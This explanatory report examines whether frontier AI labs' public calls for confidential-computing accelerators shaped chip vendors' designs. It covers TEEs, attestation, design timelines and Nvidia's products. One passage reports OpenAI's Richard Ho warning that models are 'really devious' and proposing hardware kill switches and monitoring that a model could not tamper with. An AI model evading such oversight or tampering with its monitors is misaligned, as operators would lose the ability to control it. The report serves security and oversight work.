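# AI labs' public demands for secure accelerators and their effect on chip vendors' plans

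## How security features get into an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known; Google makes the TPU and Amazon makes Trainium. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Since 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI labs (the companies that train the most capable models) have publicly called for accelerators that can prove their identity, keep weights encrypted and run a model without letting the machine's operator look inside. Vendors now sell chips that do some of this. It is harder to tell whether the labs' requests influenced those chips, because banks, hospitals and governments want much the same features and a chip takes years to design.

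### One model, from storage to chip

Companies have long encrypted data on disks and data travelling over networks, but not data in use. To run a model, an accelerator multiplies the user's input by the weights, which normally requires both to be unencrypted. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI lab Anthropic, describes it as too immature for the scale and speed of AI. The weights are therefore decrypted in a computer's memory at some point. On an ordinary server, the operating system can read that memory, and so can the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. An administrator who controls either can copy the model.

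Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data from the machine's own operator while the data is being processed. The processing happens in an isolated part of the processor or machine called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Even the operating system's kernel cannot read the TEE's memory, and debugging tools do not work inside it. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the hardware and the code it runs, which a remote party can check. The TEE and attestation both depend on a root of trust, the component whose built-in key and code every later security check relies on. Confidential inference means running a model in this way, so that the weights, the user's data, or both are hidden from the host.

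Suppose a lab wants to run its model in the data centre of a cloud provider, a company that buys accelerators and rents them out. The lab encrypts the weights and uploads them to ordinary cloud storage, where the file is useless to anyone without the key. A program called a key management service holds the key and releases it only under set conditions.

When the rented server starts up, the first code to run is stored in read-only memory on the chip. As each stage of start-up loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone has altered the code, and adds the hash to a protected register (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*). These hashes are called "measurements" in the security literature. The accelerator measures its own firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip's internal machinery, in the same way.

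Software inside the TEE then collects a report from the processor and another from the accelerator. Each report contains the measurements and a signature that only the chip it came from could have made. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU with confidential computing. According to Edgeless Systems, a confidential computing company, Nvidia burns a private key into each H100's fuses at production and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Without the certificate, as Gloria Z points out, the lab learns only that some key signed the measurements.

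In Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the key service receives the reports and forwards them to an attestation service, which compares the measurements with a list of known-good values and can send the GPU's part to a checking service that Nvidia runs. If everything matches, the key service returns a token, which the software in the TEE uses to fetch the key. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's description, the report also carries a public key made for this one exchange. The key service encrypts its answer with that public key, so only this TEE can read it, even if someone intercepts it. If an intruder had replaced the server's software with a version that copies weights, the measurements would not match and the key service would send nothing.

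Only at this point does the software decrypt the weights, inside protected memory, and the model begins to answer users.

The lab no longer has to trust the cloud provider's staff, but it still has to trust the private key at the root of trust and the approved program. If the key leaks, an attacker can forge attestations. If the program has a bug, the server will still pass attestation, which only confirms that the approved program is running. Nvidia also excludes network connections from the protection, as well as an operator switching the workload off. A lab may find it convenient to keep the key service in its own account with the same cloud provider, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief who takes over the administrator's login there can rewrite the conditions for releasing the key and decrypt the weights.

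RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five security levels for model weights. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to withstand state-backed attackers. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, the TEE at these levels must generate and keep the key itself, resist physical attack, and run only code that was audited and signed in advance.

### Accelerators with and without a TEE of their own

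CPUs had trusted execution environments (TEEs) long before accelerators did. The policy writer elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, dates ARM's version to 2004, Intel's to 2015 and AMD's to 2017. CPU TEEs are not enough for AI because the accelerator does the heavy computation and has its own memory. An attacker who can read that memory can copy the model's weights, no matter how well the CPU's memory is protected.

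One remedy is to build a TEE into the accelerator. The chip receives encrypted weights, decrypts them internally, keeps them in memory that nothing outside can read, and encrypts its output. It also disables debugging functions and performance counters, which could reveal what it is computing. In the strictest form, only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the rest of the server passes along data it cannot read. Nvidia's design is less strict because it also needs a confidential virtual machine (a virtual machine that runs as a TEE) on an Intel or AMD processor, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). The weights pass through two protected zones with an encrypted channel between them, so a flaw in the Intel or AMD part can undo the protection of the Nvidia part.

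The other remedy leaves the accelerator as it is and attaches it to the TEE on the processor. Either processor hardware or the hypervisor ensures that only the TEE can reach the accelerator, or the whole virtual machine counts as the TEE and the accelerator belongs to it. This keeps out other programs and other tenants on the same machine, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic say it "is not airtight". It gives less protection against someone who can tap the connection or use the accelerator's own debugging functions, because the data travel from processor to accelerator unencrypted.

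Encrypting the connection solves part of this problem. AMD has a technique for its Instinct accelerators that sets up an authenticated, encrypted channel from the processor's TEE to the GPU, but as elsiejang1 describes it, the GPU still has no enclave (isolated region) of its own. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise confidential computing for a machine whose accelerator has no TEE. The H100 does have a TEE, but it protects its memory by controlling access and leaves the contents unencrypted, which is one reason it does not meet RAND's demand for protection against physical attack.

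### From requirements to volume shipment

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide to chip design from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides chipmaking into thirteen stages. The first is planning, when the company decides what the chip is for and which requirements it must meet. The criteria at this stage are performance, power, silicon area, cost and time to market. Security is not among them, and a security feature takes up area and engineering time that could go to other features. Demand can still lead a company to include one. At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative told elsiejang1 that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing and that more demand might get it onto the roadmap.

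Architects then divide the chip into blocks and allocate area to each, and engineers describe every block in code. The architecture freeze, after which no major hardware feature can be added, happens during this work, no later than the milestone at which the company locks the code. After the code is locked, engineers can make only bug fixes and small corrections, each with a formal review. Before then, the cutoff is less strict. Nvidia's security engineers, for example, asked for the H100's confidential-computing hardware late in that chip's development and still got it in.

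Software then turns the locked code into a physical layout, which the company sends to the factory in a step called tape-out. Manufacture takes three to four months, after which engineers test the first samples. The first version of a complex chip rarely goes into production. Each corrected version adds months and needs a new set of masks, the stencils used in chip-making, which costs tens of millions of dollars. Integration into boards and servers follows, and then volume shipment.

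Published figures for the time from first concept to tape-out vary considerably, partly because they are measured from different starting points. Futurum Group's analyst note *Jalapeño in Nine Months* calls 18 to 24 months fast for a leading accelerator, while TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* gives the same range as typical, "and often longer". Synopsys' *Creating an AI Accelerator Chip in 18 Months with Neuchips* puts the norm at three to four years, but Synopsys sells chip-design software and was advertising a customer who had beaten the norm, so it had a reason to set it high. OpenAI reports nine months from initial design to tape-out for Jalapeño, the chip it developed with Broadcom, and credits its own AI models with part of the speed. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who visited OpenAI's laboratory, count about sixteen months from the hiring of the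 first team members.

Jalapeño also suggests how long it takes to get from tape-out to large-scale deployment. Design work began in mid-2024 and took sixteen months, which puts tape-out in about autumn 2025. Large-scale deployment was planned to begin at the end of 2026, more than a year later. This is only one chip, and a new team's first attempt, but it is also the fastest project on record from the start of design to tape-out.

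Together, these figures set rough limits on what a public request can have caused. If a hardware feature ships in volume within a year of the request, it was almost certainly already in the finished layout when the request was made. A request that reaches planners at the start of a design will lead to a shipped feature in about two and a half to three years on a quick schedule, or four to five on a slow one. A request that arrives just before the design freeze could do so sooner. AI tools may shorten these schedules, though they do little to shorten the months a wafer spends in the factory.

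### What needs new silicon

Some features have to be in the chip when it leaves the factory because a software update can't add them later. These include the fused identity key, the read-only start-up code, the barriers that stop other devices from reading protected memory, and the circuits that encrypt data at the speed of the connection.

Much of the rest is software, which can come after the chip is released. The H100 reached the market in late 2022, but customers could not use its confidential-computing hardware until Nvidia released the software for it in July 2023, according to Edgeless Systems. The services that check attestations and release keys are also software, as is most of what makes the hardware convenient to use. Superuser, a publication on open infrastructure, summarizes one engineer's talk on the subject as saying that the hardware was ready and that competition had shifted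 to software, standards and operations.

Firmware can also use existing circuits for new purposes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes adapting the H100's security features so that a chip would detect that someone had moved it across a forbidden border and shut down key functions. An experiment with Nvidia's Ampere generation, the H100's predecessor, showed the limits of this method. Those chips already had a protected memory area for copyrighted films, and engineers wrote firmware that used it for customers' data. This kept the data secret, but it could not keep the code secret or stop an attacker from tampering with the data or code. Nvidia needed new hardware for those protections.

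A separate security processor, placed beside the accelerator in a tamper-proof case, could be ready sooner than new chips with stronger security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates one to three years for the separate processor and two to five for the new chips, including the time until the new chips make up most of the stock. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes chips that would enforce agreed rules on their own use, gives a slower forecast of one to four years to change all the leading designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years until the older chips drop out of frontier work. Both forecasts are rough estimates for hardware that nobody had yet built, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.

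Security features also cost more to add in silicon than in software. A firmware update can fail without delaying a product, but tightening security on the main chip may mean delaying or replacing the whole chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observes that this runs against the vendor's commercial incentives, and Wong and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs billions of dollars. A vendor that adds security circuits before the design freeze has therefore paid far more than one that publishes a new driver, so its decision is stronger evidence of what it expects customers to want.

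### From the vendor to the lab

AI labs often rent accelerators from a cloud provider, which buys them in machines built by a server maker. A lab can use a security feature only if the chip vendor releases and maintains the firmware, the server maker supplies a configuration that supports the feature, and the cloud provider decides to offer it on the machines the lab rents.

Bringing a security feature to market can involve many companies. In October 2026, Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal, a version of its confidential computing for whole physical servers rented without a layer of virtual machines. Sina's Chinese-language report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) lists Google Cloud as extending its support to one type of machine and Cisco, Dell, HPE and Lenovo as suppliers of certified systems. In the same announcement, Nvidia extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell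 racks. It had presented the Blackwell chips in March 2024, so the 2026 additions were presumably software and testing for existing silicon. For the next generation, Vera Rubin, GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch — again* lists eleven cloud providers that are adopting the feature.

A lab's influence on a chip vendor is hard to trace because the order is in the cloud provider's name. When a cloud provider asks for confidential GPUs, it may be passing on a request from a lab or a bank, or acting for its own reasons. Influence is even harder to trace at Google and Amazon, which both design accelerators and rent them out. Labs also spread their work across providers and chips. By November 2025, Anthropic had partnerships with all three major cloud providers and used chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. elsiejang1 argues that Anthropic's weights are only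 as safe as the least secure of these chips, which gives a lab in that position a reason to press every vendor, not just the largest.

### Four grades of evidence

People outside a chip company don't see its planning meetings, so any argument that a customer influenced its plans has to be based on indirect evidence, some of it stronger than the rest.

The weakest evidence of influence is timing, when a customer group asks for a feature and the feature later appears. Because chips take so long to design, timing is more useful for ruling influence out than for establishing it. A public statement cannot have influenced hardware that ships six months later, although the same customer may have asked for the feature privately years before. Software that ships six months after a statement could be a response to it or could already have been in development.

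Evidence that AI labs influenced a security feature is stronger if the vendor names them as its audience. Nvidia does so on its product page, where it describes Confidential Bare Metal as being for "AI labs and model owners" and the versions for containers and virtual machines as being for enterprises. This is good evidence of whom Nvidia hopes to sell to, but weaker evidence of who prompted the work, because marketing departments also find audiences for features that engineers have already built.

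A contract for joint design is stronger still, because it gives the customer a say before the architecture freeze. OpenAI has one with Broadcom. When it was announced, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of putting what the company had learned from its models directly into the hardware. Such a contract proves that the customer had access to the design, but only the finished chip or its specification can show whether the customer used that access to ask for security or only for speed and lower power consumption.

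The strongest evidence is a statement by the vendor that the request caused the feature. Such statements are rare, and a vendor may be tempted to flatter its customers, but only the vendor knows why it added the feature. In one secondhand example, elsiejang1 reported hearing at the October 2025 workshop that Nvidia had begun research on confidential computing for GPUs six years earlier because one customer asked for it. That puts the request in about 2019, some four years before the feature shipped and five before the labs' first public appeals. The account does not name the customer.

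## What frontier developers have asked for since 2024

The labs' public requests run from OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, posted on 3 May 2024, to late November 2026. Their purpose changed over that time. OpenAI first wanted hardware that would protect its model weights from theft. In 2025 its head of hardware spoke of chips that could restrain a misbehaving model, and by 2026 the company was mostly talking about hiding customers' data from its own staff. Each purpose calls for somewhat different hardware, so it matters which request a vendor is said to have answered.

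### Trusted computing for accelerators

OpenAI started from the problem that model weights, unlike most other valuable files, are of little use offline. They have to sit on servers that users can reach, or on the clusters where researchers train new models, and anyone who breaks into those machines may be able to steal them. By contrast, a certificate authority, which vouches for the identity of websites, can keep its most important key permanently offline, and cryptocurrency owners can do the same with a wallet.

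The company proposed six measures: trusted computing for accelerators, isolation of networks and tenants, better operational and physical security in data centres, audits designed for AI, the use of AI in cyber defence, and continued research with redundant controls. Only trusted computing concerns the accelerator itself. OpenAI wrote that it had the potential to achieve three properties:

- A GPU can prove cryptographically that it is authentic and that nobody has tampered with it.
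- Weights stay encrypted until the GPU loads them.
- Each GPU has a unique cryptographic identity, so that a lab can encrypt weights, and a user can encrypt a request, for particular GPUs or groups of GPUs.

A unique identity for each GPU would let a lab encrypt its weights so that only its own GPUs could decrypt them. Proof of authenticity alone would not protect stolen weights, because a genuine H100 in a thief's data centre would also pass the check. OpenAI described the goal as weights that can be decrypted only by GPUs "belonging to authorized parties". The same identity would let a user's computer encrypt a question for the specific GPUs that will answer it, so that no server in between could decrypt it.

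Taken literally, OpenAI's condition that weights stay encrypted until the GPU loads them rules out decrypting them any earlier, even inside a TEE on the CPU, which is where they go first in Nvidia's H100 design. But OpenAI said the purpose was to protect the weights if the host or storage system is breached, and a TEE on the CPU also helps with that. OpenAI may have meant to allow decryption there, but it did not specify.

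In May 2024, OpenAI called confidential computing for GPUs "nascent" and noted that early versions were "just hitting the market". Nvidia already sold one, so OpenAI was asking the industry to improve an existing technology. OpenAI wrote that running large models at the necessary speed and scale would require investment in both hardware and software. It also warned that confidential computing on CPUs had had vulnerabilities and that nobody should expect the GPU versions to be flawless.

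OpenAI used the post's firmest language about cloud providers. On tenant isolation, it wrote that weights "must not be accessible" to unauthorized cloud engineers or data-centre technicians, or to anyone abusing their credentials, whereas on accelerators it described what new technology "could" and "can" do. It also wanted to stop an attacker who had broken into one customer's part of the cloud from reaching weights in another's. For physical security, it suggested research into tamper-evident systems, supply-chain checks and remote "kill switches" that would cut off a data centre or wipe its data after a break-in. A confidential accelerator would help keep the provider's staff away from the weights, but a cloud provider could meet part of the demand with access rules and its own hardware, without changing the GPU.

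OpenAI addressed the post to industry, researchers and government in general. It didn't name a chip vendor, set a deadline or offer to buy anything. Readers who wanted to help could apply for an OpenAI cybersecurity grant or a job at the company, but these would do little to help a chip vendor decide how to allocate silicon. A planner at Nvidia would have learned from the post that a very large user of GPUs liked the idea of confidential computing, but not how many confidential GPUs OpenAI would rent or how much speed it would give up to have them.

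A month later, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (5 June 2024) described how the company protected its weights in the meantime. The controls are those of a well-run cloud installation on Microsoft's Azure. Several people must approve access to storage that holds sensitive weights, and permissions expire unless renewed. The network blocks outgoing traffic except to listed destinations. Outside testers and an internal team try to break in. None of the controls the June post describes relies on an accelerator's TEE or on GPU attestation, and for future controls OpenAI referred readers back to the May post.

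Those clusters were for research, which is hard to do in a TEE that runs only approved code. OpenAI wrote that its researchers needed to change their infrastructure quickly and that exceptions to the rules were sometimes vital. The June post shows that in mid-2024 OpenAI was training its most valuable models without depending on confidential GPUs, as far as it disclosed. Its research needs could explain this, so the post doesn't show that OpenAI was indifferent to the technology, but a vendor could reasonably have concluded that the need was not yet urgent.

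### A design for the whole service

In June 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) wrote in far more detail for people who build inference services. They began by separating the interests of the company that owns the model, the user who sends it data, and the provider that runs the machines.

The model's owner wants only the inference service to have access to the weights and the architecture, the layout of the model's calculations. The owner also needs to confirm that the program requesting the weights is the one it authorized, trace where that program sends them, and defend against attempts to reconstruct them from the running model. With these protections, a lab could put its model in a third party's cloud, in a small data centre near its users, or on a customer's premises without giving the customer access to the weights or architecture.

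For users, the aim is something like an end-to-end encrypted conversation with the model, which nobody in between can read or alter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add an optional requirement that users be able to check for themselves which program handles their data and whether it keeps a copy. Without that check, the service might still treat the data confidentially, but users have to trust the model's owner that it does.

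A vendor can't tell from the phrase "confidential inference" alone whose secrets are meant to be protected, because a service can protect the owner's weights without protecting the user's questions. If the cloud provider decrypts each question when it arrives and then passes it to the TEE, the weights stay hidden from the provider, but the provider can read everything the user writes. The user's software can prevent this by checking the TEE's attestation first and then encrypting the question with a key that only this TEE can use.

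Much of the design is software that chip vendors have no part in. The program inside the TEE should contain no secrets, because anyone can reverse-engineer it, and all parties should be able to read its source code. They should also be able to compile it themselves and get an identical file. Otherwise, whoever built the program could have added hidden code. When a lab retires a faulty version, it must revoke that version's access to the key. Otherwise, an attacker could load the old program, pass attestation with it and exploit the known fault.

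Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept an accelerator with its own TEE, and also one without, provided that the processor's TEE takes control of it. Accepting both weakens the paper as a demand on vendors. However, they say that an accelerator without a TEE still needs memory encryption, internal isolation and a way to turn off debugging and monitoring "to form a secure solution", so its vendor cannot assume that customers will manage without protections on the chip. A chip with all of those is partway to having a TEE, but it still cannot attest to its own state or decrypt what it receives.

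They also list ways an accelerator's protection might fail. An attacker might read protected memory through the CPU, switch debugging back on, infer the contents of memory from side effects such as timing, or load a second program onto the accelerator that reads the first one's data. A vendor's security engineers could turn that list into test cases almost unchanged, but they couldn't do that with anything in OpenAI's post.

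The requirements are stricter at SL4 and SL5, the levels RAND designed for models whose theft would be dangerous. Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt RAND's strong recommendation to use confidential computing at these levels "when available". The TEE must generate and keep its own key, so they conclude that the key service has to run inside the TEE, rather than in the lab's cloud account or on a separate machine the lab owns. This is difficult because some TEEs based on virtual machines have no permanent storage and cannot reproduce a secret random number after a restart. One workaround is to keep a TEE running all the time and hold the key in its encrypted memory. A hardware vendor could supply secure permanent storage, so this is one of the few places where the paper identifies a missing feature, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the problem as an engineering complication and do not ask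 anyone to fix it.

For such models they go further and suggest that the lab's own staff might have no direct access to the weights from the start of training. The lab could train the model inside a TEE or, failing that, train it on hardened ordinary servers and destroy the unencrypted copies afterwards. Training is outside the paper's scope, and they leave the design of a confidential training system to others.

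RAND's advice and this paper come partly from the same people, so a vendor that heard the same request from RAND and Anthropic was not hearing from two fully independent sources. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, co-wrote RAND's report, and Irregular presented the paper as an elaboration of that report's brief directions.

For a lab running a frontier model, the largest gap in the design is the connections between accelerators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device attached to a host and put links such as Nvidia's NVLink out of scope. They also note that the biggest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model of that size needs at least thirteen of them, and they exchange data constantly while the model answers. Most of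 that data is intermediate results calculated from the user's text, so an unprotected link may put the user's privacy at greater risk than the model's weights. OpenAI's phrase "groups of GPUs" implies such links, but its post doesn't require encrypting them either.

### What OpenAI told governments

OpenAI has also raised hardware security with governments, in vaguer terms. OpenAI for Countries, its programme for building AI infrastructure with other countries, launched in 2025 with a short statement on security. OpenAI assured the United States government and its foreign partners that its protections include "hardware-backed security", strong cryptography and control over who can reach its models. It did not define "hardware-backed security" but linked to the May 2024 post. It also said that it was talking to the American officials who oversee export controls. OpenAI was making a promise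 about its own conduct to reassure governments that might worry about powerful models running abroad, and it asked nothing of chip vendors.

OpenAI's policy paper *Electrons Are Destiny* (September 2025) calls for federal loan guarantees so that AI companies can buy American-made chips in bulk. It also seeks faster permits and priority access to transformers, gas turbines and other scarce equipment. It doesn't mention accelerator security, though it has a line about common standards for data security among allied countries. The paper is mainly about energy, so the omission may not mean much. But it does have a passage on chips, and a loan guarantee is the kind of support to which a government could attach a security condition.

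### Hardware that can stop a model

That same month, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, proposed safety features for a different purpose. Ho, who had earlier led the development of Google's TPU, was speaking to the industry that builds this equipment at the AI Infra Summit in Santa Clara. The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing* reports that he said a lot of today's safety work is in software and assumes that the hardware is secure and that someone can pull the plug. Ho was unwilling to rely on that because "the models are really devious".

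He wanted real-time kill switches built into the orchestration fabric, the layer that distributes work across a cluster, and sensors in the silicon to detect abnormal patterns of computing and memory use. He also wanted secure enclaves in CPUs and accelerators, with trusted execution paths, to enforce alignment policies (rules meant to keep a model to its intended behaviour) on the chip. He called for observability as a permanent hardware feature, so that operators could monitor the machines constantly, not only when debugging. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* gives a shorter version of the list. Neither account explains the hard part, which is how a chip would recognize that a model had broken a rule.

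Ho's proposal shares some terms with OpenAI's 2024 post, but it guards against the model rather than an intruder. The kill switch in the 2024 post would isolate or wipe a data centre after a break-in, whereas Ho's would stop the model. The enclave in the post would protect the weights from theft, while in Ho's proposal it would presumably hold the rules and monitoring code where the model could not tamper with them.

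These purposes can conflict in a chip's design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want debugging functions and performance counters off while a confidential model runs, whereas Ho wants measurement running constantly. A chip could serve both purposes if it sent its readings over an encrypted channel, and only to a party that both the model's owner and the user trust. Someone would have to decide who that party is and what it may see, which Ho left open, according to The Next Platform's report of the talk.

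Ho spent most of the keynote on other topics, including memory, fast connections between chips, and racks that may one day draw a megawatt. He also wanted chip factories, packaging companies and cloud providers to coordinate so that critical parts would have two suppliers. The Next Platform thought this was easier for OpenAI to request than for any of them to grant. OpenAI was already designing its own chip with Broadcom, so Ho may have been describing goals for his own engineers as much as for the vendors in the room.

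### Hiding users' data from the lab

In the May 2024 post, user privacy was half of one of three properties. By 2025 it had become a public commitment in its own right. Encryption protects less in a chatbot than in a messaging app, because the company is one end of the conversation instead of a relay between two users. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (August 2025) explains the difficulty this posed for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was considering encryption for ChatGPT's temporary chats. Encrypting messages in transit would still leave OpenAI with their contents, which the police could request. Features such as long-term memory also need access to the user's data. Apple had solved part of the problem with Private Cloud Compute, in which its servers answer questions without making the data broadly available to the company.

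OpenAI committed itself further in November 2025, while it was fighting a demand from the New York Times for users' conversations. It said in a public post that its long-term roadmap included client-side encryption, in which the user's own device encrypts messages, and that this would help keep conversations inaccessible to anyone else, "even OpenAI". OpenAI was addressing its users, and indirectly the court, and did not ask chip vendors for anything. But it can keep this promise only with confidential computing. A model cannot compute on ordinary encrypted text, and homomorphic encryption is too slow, so the messages have to be decrypted somewhere. If OpenAI is to have no access at that moment, the decryption must happen in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that covers the accelerator.

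The argument moved to business customers in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic had begun requiring customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models at the time, to let it keep their data for 30 days. OpenAI's explanation for such rules is that some misuse is visible only across many conversations, such as when someone repeatedly probes a model's safeguards or splits a harmful project between accounts, so a company that deletes all data immediately cannot detect it.

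On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) described automated systems that look for patterns across related conversations while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure. In a version still under development, OpenAI would store the text, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. If the systems find something, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity, but its staff do not see the text. Customers can investigate the alert and choose whether to share more. In September, Anthropic announced a similar scheme called EFS. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report, EFS keeps the data in the customer's cloud account under the customer's own keys and sends any warnings straight to the customer.

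As described, both schemes mainly govern where text is stored and who holds the key to it. They don't by themselves protect the text while a model is processing it. OpenAI made no request to chip vendors in its August post. It wrote that it had heard its customers "loud and clear" and that they were shaping the system, and it mentioned financial records and health data among the information they handle. So by August 2026, the lab was at least partly passing on what regulated customers wanted from it.

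In the 2026 USENIX Security talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds private infrastructure, argued that hardware-based confidential computing and remote attestation can support strong safeguards without staff routinely reading people's data. The abstract also lists difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Every update changes the measurements that attestation checks, so someone has to approve the new values each time. Tetali invited the security community to help set standards, a request to researchers that came two years after OpenAI first said much the same to "the AI and security communities".

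The clearest and most recent commitment comes from OpenAI. On 25 November 2026, Altman announced that a small group of customers had begun testing Private Inference, which the company had introduced at its developer conference in September. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes a service that processes prompts and replies in isolated hardware whose state outsiders can verify, so that in theory even OpenAI's engineers cannot read them. The service is in alpha, with no published price or general release date, but OpenAI also said it was expanding its confidential-computing capacity for a much wider rollout.

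That remark may matter more to a vendor than all the earlier posts together, since a company that is adding capacity has to obtain suitable machines from someone. It comes closer to a purchase commitment than any of the other statements. It cannot have shaped the hardware used in the test, because the vendor must have settled that design long before November 2026. If it influences any chips, they will be ones that arrive near the end of the decade.

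### Developers that can ask their own engineers

Google develops frontier models, designs the TPU and rents out machines, so it can tell its own chip designers what it wants without publishing anything. Its public material is aimed at customers. Google Cloud offers software that encrypts a prompt on the customer's computer and sends it to an inference server in a TEE, after checking that the server is running an authorized program. This is close to what OpenAI wanted in 2024 for users' requests, except that the customer encrypts for a verified server rather than for particular GPUs.

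According to the essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Google and Apple have both brought confidential computing to their own chips. Its author complains that there is little public information on how they did it, and the lack of documentation also limited the author's lengthy work reverse-engineering Nvidia's confidential computing. The security firm Trail of Bits has reviewed Meta's Private Processing service. Users who want to check a service for themselves depend on outside researchers being able to do such work. Neither OpenAI's 2024 post nor the Anthropic paper asks chip vendors to publish more about their designs.

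### How much a vendor could build from

A specification that engineers could test for weights that stay encrypted until the GPU loads them would have to state how fast the chip must decrypt, where the key is kept, whether memory is also encrypted, which physical attacks the chip must withstand, and how several accelerators share one model. OpenAI specified none of this in 2024. Pattern Labs and Anthropic specify some of it, for example that only the accelerator can obtain the key in their strictest arrangement. They do not say how fast decryption must be, what format the attestation report should take, or how much physical tampering the chip must survive.

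More exact requirements probably exist in private. An OpenAI job advertisement for a hardware security architect lists the task of aligning partners' hardware with the company's "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements". The public statements may therefore understate what developers have asked vendors for.

The vagueness of these requests also limits how well a matching product can show that a vendor responded to them. Almost any accelerator with a signed identity and some encryption could seem to answer OpenAI's post, including one designed for banks. A product that matched a more specific request, such as a key that never leaves the accelerator or Ho's sensors for abnormal computing patterns, would be stronger evidence. The table sorts the statements by how much a vendor could do with them, though none is a complete specification.

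| Date | Statement | Addressed to | What it implies for the accelerator | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI, six security measures | Industry, researchers and government | Own identity, attestation, weights encrypted until loaded | Wish |
| June 2025 | Pattern Labs and Anthropic, confidential inference | Builders of inference services | Its own TEE, or isolation and memory encryption under the processor's TEE | Design for existing hardware; the passages on accelerators with a TEE come closest to a specification |
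| 2025 | OpenAI, security statement for OpenAI for Countries | US and partner governments | "Hardware-backed security", undefined | Wish, in the form of a promise about its own conduct |
| September 2025 | Richard Ho's talk, in The Next Platform | Chip and data-centre industry | Enclaves, sensors for abnormal activity, constant monitoring | Wish |
| November 2025 | OpenAI, client-side encryption | ChatGPT users | None stated; in practice a TEE that covers the accelerator | Wish |
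| August 2026 | OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | Business customers | None stated | Design for existing hardware |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's EFS, in 凤凰网 | Business customers | None stated | Design for existing hardware |
| 2026 | Tetali, conference talk | Security researchers | Confidential computing and attestation in general | Wish |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's Private Inference, in Faisal | Business customers | Attested confidential computing, in growing quantity | Design for existing hardware |

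## The case that AI labs move vendors' plans

The strongest case for the labs' influence rests on private contact with vendors. The labs' public statements gave vendors little to build from, but a very large customer's engineers can raise its requirements directly with the vendor's engineers. Labs run their models on new hardware before most customers have it, sign agreements to work on future chips, and buy so much that a vendor can't ignore them. The public then sees only the results, such as a security product that Nvidia presents as made for labs. This argument is an inference from what the companies have published, and neither Nvidia nor a lab has put it forward in these terms.

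### What Nvidia launched in October 2026

On 21 October 2026, Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal for frontier model developers who run their models on other companies' servers. According to Sina, it uses hardware isolation, attestation and access controls to protect the model and the data in memory and during execution. Each server is dedicated to one customer, and the developer manages its own software on it. The server may belong to a large cloud provider, a business, or a neocloud, a newer kind of provider that mainly rents out GPUs.

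A lab that rents bare metal doesn't have to trust a provider's hypervisor, because none runs between the lab's operating system and the hardware. But the provider still has physical access to the server, can usually reach it through a separate management processor, and may have changed the firmware before the lab started using it. Attestation lets the lab check the machine before releasing the key to its weights. Nvidia writes on its product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, that labs "operate and verify the environment themselves" and that the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary.

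A lab has practical reasons to want its own software stack. Frontier developers tune their code closely to the chip. Anthropic, for example, describes its engineers writing low-level kernels, the small programs that run directly on an accelerator, for Amazon's Trainium. A virtualization layer that someone else maintains hinders this work. It also complicates attestation, because the provider may update the layer without asking the lab, which changes the measurements. A lab that controls its own stack has to patch and approve everything itself, which is easier for a company with a large infrastructure team than for a hospital.

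Nvidia's other two versions suit labs that supply a model to run on a customer's system. Confidential Virtual Machines are for businesses that already use virtual machines, and the hardware protects each one from the host. In Nvidia's published reference design for them, the model provider holds the decryption keys, while the business that owns the data controls which inputs, outputs and operating data may pass. Confidential Containers do something similar for businesses that use Kubernetes, the standard software for running applications in containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs). Each pod, or group of containers, gets its own protected environment, and the business can keep its existing tools.

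The virtual-machine and container versions have also been awkward for very large models, because a frontier model needs a dozen or more GPUs working together. When Nvidia released a confidential mode for its Blackwell B200 GPU, each virtual machine could have only one GPU in that mode, and encrypted transfers between the virtual machine and the GPU went through a staging area called a bounce buffer. According to Nvidia's *Release Notes*, the first full release of the container version supported single H100s and H200s and a multi-GPU arrangement for the H100.

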